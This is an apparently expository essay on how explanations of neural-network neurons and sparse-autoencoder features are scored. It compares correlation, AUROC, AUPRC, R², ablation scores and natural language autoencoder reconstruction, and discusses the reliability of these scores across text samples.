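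Explanations that are too broad tend to err on related inputs, so adding random labels imitates them only crudely. The researchers therefore repeated the test using the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They call the results essentially identical, which is true of the metrics that passed. But AUROC fell for 52% of the neurons, up from 17% with random labels, and balanced accuracy fell for 65%, up from none. Both metrics still failed, though less badly.

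### Why rare features change the result

If we add 994 pictures of empty landscapes to the six pictures of animals, the neuron is active on three of the 1,000 pictures. The explanation "animal" covers those three plus the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. It is still wrong about half the pictures it covers, so its precision, IoU and AUPRC stay at 0.5. But its accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.997 and its AUROC from 0.5 to 0.998, because both also count the landscapes it correctly excludes. Pearson's r, which was undefined for the six pictures alone, is now 0.71.

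The same arithmetic explains the results on the ideal neurons. If a neuron is active on a share γ of the inputs, doubling the number of positive labels lowers IoU by 0.5 and F1 by a third, however small γ is. It lowers accuracy by γ and balanced accuracy by γ/(2(1 − γ)). For a neuron active on 0.1% of the inputs, balanced accuracy falls by 0.0005, which is below the threshold for counting as a drop. With a smaller threshold this drop would count, but the same failure would then appear in rarer neurons.

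It does not follow that AUROC is wrong whenever the active cases are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that AUPRC is always better on such data. They show that, without ties,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FPR}(t)] \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{inactive})\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{prediction} > t)}\right]$$

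Here t is the prediction for a randomly chosen active case, and FPR(t) is the share of inactive cases with predictions above t. AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC divides FPR(t) by the share of all cases with predictions above t. A false positive therefore lowers AUPRC more when it is among the highest predictions, where there are few cases.

Which metric is better therefore depends on the question. The explanation "animal" wrongly covers three of the 997 inactive pictures, and those three are half of the six pictures it covers. Someone who reads an explanation to learn when the neuron fires cares about the three in six. The Extra Labels Test requires a metric to reflect that error rate, which is reasonable for explanations but is still a choice.

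AUPRC is also biased toward groups with more positive cases. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% positive cases in one and 1% in the other. When they chose changes to the predictions by AUPRC, the predictions improved mainly for the 5% group. If a feature fires often in computer code and rarely in prose, choosing explanations by AUPRC could similarly favor those that predict its activations well in code.

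Spearman's correlation fails on real neurons because it depends mostly on the order of inputs that barely activate the neuron. If those small activations all differ slightly, a yes-or-no label that perfectly identifies the 0.1% of inputs with the highest activations gets a Spearman correlation of only about 0.05. Its failure on the ideal neurons is less convincing, because their activations are all 0 or 1, and Spearman and Pearson are identical for two such lists if tied values share their average rank. The paper reports different results for Spearman and Pearson, so its calculation must have ranked tied values in some order instead of giving them the same rank.

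### Top-and-random sampling again

Pearson's correlation passed both tests on the full data. But under top-and-random sampling, with 25 inputs drawn from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random, the score fell in only 60% of the cases with extra labels. For ideal neurons, it fell in 92.8% of the tests when the neuron was active on 10% of the inputs, 22.6% at 1%, and 2.7% at 0.1%. These rates almost exactly match the chance that 25 random inputs include at least one false alarm, so the sampling accounts for the failure. The researchers give the same reason for the low F1 scores that Huang and colleagues found among OpenAI's best explanations.

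The result probably overstates the problem for OpenAI's procedure. Each input in the GPT-2 settings was a single token, whereas a simulation test scores every token in the chosen texts and so detects more false alarms.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, used Pearson's correlation for its study with human raters because the metric had passed both tests. The paper also evaluated a simple replacement for top-and-random sampling that doesn't require guessing where the concept occurs. This method samples inputs roughly in proportion to their squared standardized activation, then corrects for the oversampling. It was less efficient than using SigLIP's guesses but much better than uniform sampling.

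### Neurons whose function is known

A metric can pass both tests and still be poor at identifying the right explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* therefore includes a second experiment on neurons whose function the researchers already knew. Most were output neurons, such as an image classifier's neuron for a particular class. Others came from models trained to recognize named attributes of birds, such as wing color.

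The researchers scored every neuron with every explanation in a list that included the right one for each. They then pooled all the pairs and checked whether the correct pairs had higher scores than the incorrect ones, using AUPRC as the summary. A perfect metric would get 1, and random scores would get close to 0. These are the averages over ten settings:

| Metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 |
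| Cosine | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| AUROC | 0.765 |
| Recall | 0.672 |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 |

This is the best published evidence for correlation. Pearson correlation came first or close to first in nearly every setting, but top-and-random sampling lowered scores substantially. For the output neurons of GPT-2 small, it reduced Pearson's score from 0.99 on the full data to 0.67.

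Pearson correlation's lead over the other passing metrics is less secure. Four of the ten settings use the same image classifier, so they are not independent. The result also depends on the source of the concept labels. Three of the ImageNet and Places settings used SigLIP's graded predictions as labels, and AUPRC beat Pearson in all three (0.987 against 0.974, 0.751 against 0.703, and 0.867 against 0.833). Pearson beat AUPRC in the other seven settings.

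The three settings that use SigLIP are the most like simulation, because a model supplies graded predictions. AUPRC depends only on the order of those predictions, whereas r also falls when their relation to the activations is curved. That relation may be curved for SigLIP, but the paper doesn't test this.

The design also favors metrics that don't depend on the size of a neuron's activations, because it pools pairs from different neurons. Mean activation difference, which does depend on size, averaged 0.695. It fell to 0.187 in one setting that added neurons for broad categories to those for single classes.

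An explanation in this experiment is only the name of a class, so it doesn't predict specific activation levels. The experiment therefore shows that r is good at finding which concept a neuron responds to, but it gives no evidence that a high r means the predicted values are right. Fitting a line to each neuron's labels and using R² instead would rank all pairs with positive correlations in the same order, because R² would equal r².

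The researchers warn against relying too heavily on these results, because output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden units that people want to explain. Training gives each output neuron a single, named task, which hidden neurons often don't have.

### A third test, with shifted and stretched predictions

Both sanity tests change which inputs carry a label but not the level or scale of the predictions, so they could not have shown that r ignores level and scale. The researchers came close to testing this when they added 1 to every activation of the neurons for bird attributes. Cosine's result in the known-function experiment fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other metric's result changed.

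They count this against cosine, arguing that a hidden neuron's average activation has no functional importance because the next layer can absorb a constant into its biases. The argument is good for ordinary neurons but not for SAE features, because zero means "off" for those. They also shifted the activations rather than the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a simulator predicts the wrong level.

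We can illustrate a third test with the earlier feature, which has an activation of 5 on ten tokens and 0 on the other 990. Starting from perfect predictions, we can make them worse in four ways: replace five of the ten active predictions with 0, predict 5 on ten inactive tokens, add 0.5 to every prediction, or double every prediction.

| Metric | Five activations missed | Ten false alarms | All 0.5 too high | All doubled |
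|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spearman, ties averaged | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUPRC | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| CCC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| R² | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The last three kinds of damage all produce a mean squared error of 0.25, so they have the same R². Pearson falls to 0.70 for the false alarms and stays at 1 for the other two. Of the five metrics that passed the published tests, only cosine is sure to fall when the predictions shift, and it stays at 1 when they double.

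F1 and IoU depend on the cut-off for calling a prediction "active". If the cut-off is zero, adding 0.5 to every prediction makes all 1,000 tokens count as active, and F1 drops to 0.02. If the cut-off is 2.5, or if the researcher always counts the ten highest predictions as active, F1 stays at 1.

Because the scale of a simulator's raw ratings is arbitrary, this third test makes sense only for calibrated predictions on new texts.

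Unlike most of the classification metrics, r can detect when a simulator picks the right tokens but gets the relative sizes of their activations wrong. The simulator that swapped the "don't stop" feature's activations of 2 and 6 had an r of only 0.59. With a cut-off at zero, its precision, recall, F1, IoU, AUROC and AUPRC are all 1, because it correctly predicted which tokens the feature fires on. The published tests could not have shown this advantage of correlation, because their labels only record whether a concept is present.

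## Putting predicted activations back into the model

When predicted activations replace a feature's real ones, they need to be in the same units, because the next layer multiplies them by fixed weights.

### The ablation score

Bills and colleagues built a test on such replacements. They compared GPT-2 XL's normal output with its output when the simulator's predictions replaced one neuron's activations, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, they also fixed the neuron at its mean activation, so that it carried no information about the text. Atkinson and Feucht write the result, called the ablation score, as

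$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, n is the neuron's activation, s(x) is the simulator's prediction and μ is the neuron's mean activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical. "Avg" is the average over the tokens in the text. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged, 0 if they change it as much as the mean does, and negative if they change it more.

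The ablation score has the same form as R², but uses changes in output instead of errors in activation. For small errors, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so at token t it is about $k_t (p_t - a_t)^2$, where $k_t$ is the output's sensitivity to the neuron at that token. If the sensitivity is the same at every token, and we ignore the effect of one token's error on later tokens, the ablation score is about equal to R².

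In the wolf sentence, inserting the raw ratings would triple the neuron's activation on "Will". R² for the five tokens would be about −16, compared with 0.89 after a least-squares fit.

Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score. This may be because least-squares fitting makes R² equal to r², so correlation determines how much error is left. Correlation could not predict the ablation score of unfitted ratings, because those ratings might be wrong by any amount.

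Even after fitting, R² and the ablation score can differ if the feature affects the output more on some tokens than on others. For example, the "don't stop" feature activates at 6 on ten tokens and at 2 on ten others, while the fitted simulator predicts 4 on all twenty, which gives an R² of 0.80. The ablation score is 0.89 if the feature affects the output only where its activation is 6, but −0.09, slightly worse than using the mean, if it affects the output only where its activation is 2.

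### Correlation and ablation in vision models

In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng scored explanations of image-classifier neurons by both correlation and ablation. They used SigLIP as the simulator and put the value $c \cdot s + d$ into the classifier, where $s$ is the simulated activation and $c$ and $d$ are the slope and intercept of a fitted line. Their ablation score uses the absolute change in the classifier's loss on each image instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A wrong activation sometimes improves a classification by luck, and without absolute values these improvements would cancel out some of the damage.

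They tested five explanation methods on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect were existing methods that focus on a neuron's highest activations. The other two were versions of their own method, Linear Explanations, one using human labels and the other using a smaller SigLIP model. The last column of this table is calculated from the average correlation, as explained below.

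| Method | Average r | Ablation score, least-squares c and d | Ablation score, tuned c and d | $1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Linear Explanations, labels | 0.292 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

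Correlation and ablation rank the five methods in the same order. But an ablation score of 0.073 means the predictions removed only about 7% of the disturbance caused by fixing the neuron at its mean, even though a correlation of 0.377 looks respectable. Oikarinen and Weng report that, across explanations, the ablation score had a clear quadratic relationship to the correlation.

A simple model gives nearly the same numbers. For small errors, the change in loss is proportional to the error, not its square. Suppose the activations and the fitted errors both follow normal distributions and the loss is equally sensitive on every image. Fitting then multiplies the average absolute error by $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which gives the formula in the last column. The formula comes within about 0.001 of the tuned scores for both versions of Linear Explanations but is too low for the other methods, partly because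 their correlations vary between neurons, which makes the average of r² exceed the square of the average r.

The low ablation scores are roughly what the correlations imply, so they aren't evidence of a separate fault. By the same formula, even predictions with a correlation of 0.8 would remove only 40% of the disturbance.

Tuning c and d by gradient descent on the classifier's loss, instead of fitting them by least squares, raised the ablation scores by 15% to 49% without changing the ranking of the methods. The scale that best predicts a neuron's activations therefore differs slightly from the one that best preserves the classifier's behavior.

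The SigLIP version of Linear Explanations had the advantage of a simulator from the same family of models. With a simulator from the older CLIP family, its average correlation fell from 0.377 to 0.296, but it was still the best of the five. Oikarinen and Weng had used different models to explain and simulate because a simulator that shares the explainer's misunderstandings, or shares a code that people can't read, could give a bad explanation a high score.

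They tested on 10,000 ordinary images instead of the most activating ones, because weaker activations also matter. They set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero and measured how much the accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. Tests on top-activating inputs therefore miss most of what such a neuron does. This wouldn't hold for a sparse autoencoder feature that is inactive on most inputs, because setting a zero activation to zero has no effect. Most of Bills and colleagues' explanations also did poorly on random texts, with ablation scores close to 0.

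### Rewriting one layer in English

Replacing one neuron's activations at a time can make poor explanations look harmless, because the rest of the model still works normally. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried replacing the activations of thousands of features at once in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They started with the feed-forward network in the sixth layer, which contains that layer's neurons.

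They first trained a transcoder to imitate this network. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the network's output from its input instead of rebuilding its own input. Theirs had 32,768 features, of which it kept only the 32 most active on each token:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The TopK function sets all but the 32 largest values to zero, and $W_2$ turns the remaining ones into an output. Adding the $W_{\text{skip}}$ term, a direct linear path from input to output, improved the imitation.

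An automated pipeline then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature. Llama 3 Instruct 8B received an explanation and a text, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token matched the explanation. As in OpenAI's procedure, the prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. These predictions replaced the feature activations that the transcoder would have calculated. Testing all the features on 10,000 texts took about 327 million predictions.

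The simulator predicted high activations several orders of magnitude too often, and putting its raw predictions into Pythia raised the loss to that of a model that had barely begun training. Paulo and Belrose therefore used quantile fitting on each feature to give the predictions the same distribution as the real activations. They then applied TopK again to keep at most 32 features active.

When predicted activations replaced the real ones for every feature, Pythia performed like a checkpoint from 10–15% of the way through its training. Setting the layer's output to zero hurt performance about as much. A simulator that predicted "inactive" every time, regardless of the explanation, would have done only slightly worse. Replacing the residual stream (the vector passed between layers) with a simulated sparse autoencoder gave similar results.

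The transcoder itself accounts for part of this loss. Even with its real activations, it reduced Pythia to the level of a version trained on 25% of the data. Perfect explanations could not have done better, so the test could distinguish good simulations from useless ones only within a narrow range.

Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the features. Replacing the features whose explanations had the best detection scores did only slightly less damage than zeroing them, while replacing a random selection did more damage than zeroing. Explanations with higher detection scores also had higher sensitivity (recall) and higher specificity, which is the share of inactive cases correctly predicted to be inactive. Detection scores therefore helped to pick the better explanations.

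The fit was probably poor because it relied on so few active tokens. The average feature is active on 32 of every 32,768 tokens, or about one in 1,000. Paulo and Belrose had true activations for 10 million tokens but predictions for only 10,000, and a typical feature would be active on about ten of those. With only 1,000 predictions, or about one active token, the results were much worse. When they matched the predictions to the true distribution on the test texts, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. This gave the simulator information it wouldn't normally have about how often and how strongly each feature fired, but not where.

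### How rare false alarms add up

Paulo and Belrose blame low specificity for most of the damage. They estimate that it averaged about 80%, and point out that even 99% would be far too low, because the simulator has so many chances to be wrong on every token. If 32 features are active, 32,736 are not. This table assumes that the simulator never misses an active feature and that all activations are equally strong:

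| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted activations that are real | r for an average feature on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% | 0.06 |
| 99% | 327 | 9% | 0.30 |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% | 0.70 |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% | 0.95 |

Each false alarm adds its feature's direction to the layer's output. Assume that these directions have the same length and are roughly perpendicular, so that the squared errors add up. If the squared length of one correct activation is 1, setting every feature to zero gives an error of 32, one for each active feature. A simulator that finds every active feature but has a specificity of 99% raises 327 false alarms, which give an error of 327, about ten times as much.

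Quantile fitting and TopK remove most of the false alarms, but they also remove some correct predictions. If the simulator marks exactly 32 features as active and 8 of them are right, the output is missing 24 correct directions and includes 24 wrong ones. The error is 48, which is still worse than the error of 32 from zeroing the layer. In this simplified case, the simulator must get more than half of its 32 choices right before the rewritten layer is better than zeroing.

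Part of the damage comes from inserting uncertain predictions at full strength, as quantile fitting does. A least-squares fit would set each of the 32 predictions to a quarter of its full strength, because only a quarter of them are right. The error would then be 30, slightly less than the error from zeroing. Paulo and Belrose don't report trying a least-squares fit, which might have beaten zeroing, though probably not by much.

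The arithmetic overestimates the error if the simulator mostly confuses features with similar meanings. For example, if it activates a feature for "Monday" instead of one for "Tuesday", and their directions are similar, the output may be nearly right. The arithmetic underestimates the error if many of the wrongly activated features have similar directions, because their errors then reinforce each other.

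The usual tests of single explanations can't detect false-alarm rates this low. If an explanation has a specificity of 99%, a detection test with 100 non-activating texts has a 37% chance of finding no false alarms. Correlation would reveal the problem more clearly, as the last column of the table shows, but only if researchers computed it on ordinary text or reweighted their sample to match ordinary text.

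The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations or the simulator were at fault. A one-sentence explanation may omit the details needed to rule out similar contexts, as Paulo and Belrose argue, but an 8-billion-parameter model may also fail to use details that the explanation includes. Far better simulators exist now, but to be useful for this purpose they would still need to limit false positives to at most about one in 1,000 inactive features.

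### Rebuilding whole activation vectors from text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid the problem of units by using a model trained to turn text back into activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector, which is the full list of activations at one layer for one token, and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone.

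If h is the original vector, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the mean vector, the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is R² for whole vectors, computed from totals. After initial training on summaries written by Claude, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. It rose to 0.6 to 0.8 with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. Every vector was first scaled to length 1, so these figures do not depend on predicting the vector's original length.

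An FVE of 0.7 can't be compared with a simulation score of 0.7, because a simulation score measures predictions of one feature across many tokens, while an NLA describes the whole activation vector at one layer for one token. When we split the vector into perpendicular directions, the FVE is the average of their R² values, weighted by each direction's share of the total variance. If a direction with 0.1% of the variance were missing from every reconstruction, the FVE would fall by at most 0.001. A high FVE is therefore no evidence that the text describes any particular feature correctly.

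A high FVE also doesn't guarantee that the statements in the text are true. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto took the cosine between original and rebuilt vectors, subtracted the average cosine for mismatched pairs, and divided by one minus that average, which is the same kind of correction that Zegers applied to cosine. The NLA scored 0.84. Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives and rebuilt the vectors. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share may be higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. But the score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the text and fell sharply when the content words were masked, so it seems to depend more on the general topic than on specific facts.

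Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false details in the descriptions, usually on the right theme. For example, a description might name a king from the right dynasty whom the text didn't mention. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims reliably. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction only tests whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a false description may contain enough. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this argument. A scoring model used the descriptions to pick the right activation out of 40 in 95% of cases, but the reconstruction error tracked the wording of a description rather than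 its truth.

Training the reconstructor together with the verbalizer also risks the pair developing a private code, which Oikarinen and Weng wanted to avoid by using separate models. Dingeto found such codes in artificial tasks where the right answers were known. False wording helped the jointly trained reconstructor, but an independently trained one could not use most of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in their own NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

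It is also unclear how closely FVE tracks usefulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, within each training run, the descriptions predicted model behavior better as FVE rose. But the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did best on four of five evaluations, even though it had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models. This comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in other ways. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but that long training could make some of them worse.

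The two main studies of false details differ on whether training increases them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details and usefulness both increased during the same kind of training. That study used Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models rather than Claude, which may explain the difference.

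Lek and colleagues partly blame the goal of producing a single best reconstruction. Two descriptions may fit different ranges of activations that have the same average, and squared error then gives both the same best possible score. Simulated activations are also averages, so they have a similar ambiguity. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. It kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

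### Should effects on the output count for more?

The best argument for testing outputs is that activations matter only through their effects on the model's computation. R² penalizes an error equally whether or not it affects the next layer. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes a related distinction between information a neuron encodes and information the model uses. A neuron may respond reliably to city names while contributing nothing to the model's answers about those cities, and neither correlation nor R² would reveal this.

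Ablation scores are less informative for neurons that have little or no effect on the output. If a neuron has no effect, replacing its activations with the predictions or with the mean activation changes nothing, and the score is zero divided by zero. If the effect is tiny, the score is a ratio of two tiny numbers and may be mostly noise. Researchers therefore also need to report the denominator, which shows how much the neuron affects the output.

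A high ablation score also doesn't mean that the explanation describes the neuron's effect. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The explanation "periods" predicts the activations equally well in both cases, so its ablation score could be 1 in both, even though it omits the neuron's effect. *Beyond Top Activations* separates explanations of what activates a neuron from explanations of how its activation changes the output. Ablation scoring tests the first kind by measuring how the output changes when predicted activations replace the real ones, but testing the second kind requires predicting how the neuron changes the output.

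One way to test a description is to change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet that it normally completed with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the scaled difference between the two vectors to the real activation. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt mouse vector had no such effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA from a different layer. So a description can identify a direction that influences the output even when the vector rebuilt from it can't replace the whole activation.

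Output tests also depend on what researchers compare the predictions with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, note that there is no consensus on which value should replace a component when measuring its importance. For a feature that fires at 5 on 1% of tokens, the mean is 0.05, so choosing between the mean and zero makes little difference. For a neuron that usually rests at −0.5, zero is an unusual value and may disrupt the model, which would make mediocre predictions look good by comparison. Language models can also partly compensate when a component stops working, to a degree that varies between prompts. A small change in the output may therefore mean that the prediction was accurate or that other components made up for its error.

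Output tests should come first when the aim is to run the model on predicted activations, as Paulo and Belrose tried to do. Activation agreement still helps find the cause of a failure, because the loss alone doesn't show which of the 32,768 features were predicted badly. In the earlier example of a monitoring system with an alarm threshold of 3, activation agreement should come first because the system reads the activation directly. Predicting 2 when the true value is 4 causes a missed alarm, even if the model's output would have been the same.

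## How the choice of metric changes conclusions, and what to report

Researchers use explanation scores to decide which explainer to use, which SAE to train and which features to study. A different metric can reverse those decisions. For example, Li and colleagues compared their fine-tuned explainers with two simpler ways of describing SAE features. One copies the description of the most similar feature in the training set. The other, SelfIE, inserts the feature's direction into an ordinary Llama model and asks the model what it means. When a language model judged how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions, copying scored 0.585 and SelfIE scored 0.401. On simulation, SelfIE scored higher, with 0.364 against 0.337 for copying.

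Comparisons of SAEs have the same problem. *Jumping Ahead* reported a small gain in mean correlation for its new design, but in 405 judgments, its five human raters found features from all three designs about equally interpretable. The human study may have been too small to detect such a gain, or the gain may not matter to people.

### Varying the test while keeping the feature

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a feature's score depends on details of the test. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scores. Three were simulation, detection and fuzzing. For the fourth, purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the explained concept, and the score is high if the feature activates most strongly on the texts that do. The researchers varied one part of the test at a time:

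- the collection of texts (the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the random draw, with five draws of ten texts from each feature's 100 most activating ones
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

They then computed an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

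| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The simulation score barely changes when someone rewords an explanation, which suggests that it depends on the explanation's meaning. But a feature's score on one draw of texts is almost useless for predicting its score on another. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

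A low ICC across text collections is less worrying, because a feature may respond to something that occurs in code but not in Wikipedia. But Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, where this explanation is less convincing.

The researchers also divided the variance among the five factors they had varied. The paper's main text attributes 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores to the draw, but an appendix table gives 50%, with 38% for the text collection and 2% for the SAE's architecture. The table's shares add up to about 100% without including differences between features, so they show only how much the factors contributed relative to each other.

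The architecture comparison used Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups. On Pythia, a Matryoshka SAE scored lower than a standard one on simulation (d = −0.44, a small-to-medium effect), nearly the same on fuzzing (d = 0.01), and slightly higher on detection (means of 0.678 and 0.658). On Apertus, the Matryoshka SAE scored higher on simulation (0.675 against 0.637). A researcher could therefore report that either design is more interpretable, or that they are equal, by choosing the metric and the model.

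### Why the simulation scores moved so much

Part of the instability probably comes from the small size of the test. The published simulation prompt calls for one rating per text, so each correlation may be computed from only ten or twenty pairs of ratings and activations. If the ratings were unrelated to the activations, the correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.33 with ten pairs and 0.23 with twenty. The features' scores within each draw had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35, so chance alone could produce about as much spread.

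The draws also came from each feature's top 100 texts, which narrows the range of activations and so tends to lower r. For many features the pool can't have contained 100 activating texts, because only 143 of 258 Pythia features had at least ten in the Pile sample.

Scores seem to vary less when the tests are larger. Choi and colleagues scored the explanations of 100 neurons on two separate sets of texts, pooling the tokens from 25 texts in each set. The two scores were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average. Both sets consisted mostly of top-activating texts, so the comparison doesn't show that the scores would be similar on ordinary text. But it suggests that van der Ben and colleagues' results are partly due to small tests rather than to correlation itself.

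### Stable means and unstable rankings

Suppose two features score 0.9 and 0.1 on one collection of texts, and 0.1 and 0.9 on another. The mean is 0.5 both times, but the better-explained feature is different each time. With hundreds of features, independent errors nearly cancel in the mean, but the individual scores are as noisy as before.

Across the four text collections, Pythia's mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71, while the ICC was 0.03. The rankings also changed between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features under different conditions and divided their overlap by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation on Pythia, this ratio was 0.8 across draws, meaning two top-ten lists shared a feature only about once in three comparisons. Across paraphrases, the ratio was 28, or about seven shared features out of ten. A researcher who used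 a single draw to pick ten well-explained features to study by hand would therefore get a nearly random selection.

The paper describes mean scores as stable across most conditions, but the mean simulation score varied widely across draws. On Pythia, the five means were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Sampling error can't explain this if each feature's texts were drawn independently, because the mean of 239 features with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a standard error of only 0.02. Something in each draw must have raised or lowered most features' scores together. The same random seed may have picked texts at the same ranks for every feature, but the paper doesn't say whether it did.

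These shifts also lower the ICC, because the form used for the draws measures absolute agreement and counts them as disagreement. The published means and standard deviations imply that the consistency form would be about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The rankings are therefore still unreliable, but the negative ICC values come from the shifts.

The shifts are the more serious problem when comparing two SAEs. The mean scores of the five draws have a standard deviation of 0.24, which is larger than the difference of 0.15 between the Matryoshka and standard SAEs on Pythia. A confidence interval calculated from the spread between features in one draw would be about ±0.04 and would not account for the variation between draws. Treating the five draws as the sample gives a mean simulation score of 0.19 ± 0.30.

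Detection has the opposite pattern. Its ICC across draws on Pythia was only 0.18, but a single feature's detection score had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between draws, compared with 0.35 for simulation. The ICC is low because nearly all features got similar detection scores, so there were few stable differences between them. This is the problem of range again, which a standard deviation in the score's own units avoids.

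Averages of detection-style scores can be quite repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The automated-interpretability score, for which a language model predicts whether a feature fires on each text, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Two SAEs tested once each would need to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to exceed this noise.

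Repeatable metrics can still disagree. Chanin trained four very different SAEs and ranked them by several of the benchmark's metrics. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44, but it was 0.08 for four SAEs that differed in only one setting. Most papers that propose a new SAE design report small differences, where the choice of metric matters most.

### Reliability is not validity

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether scores are repeatable, not whether they measure how well an explanation describes a feature. Chanin points out that any repeatable function of a feature, even an arbitrary one, would pass a test of repeatability. For example, you could not tell from r that a simulator doubles every activation, however many more draws you took.

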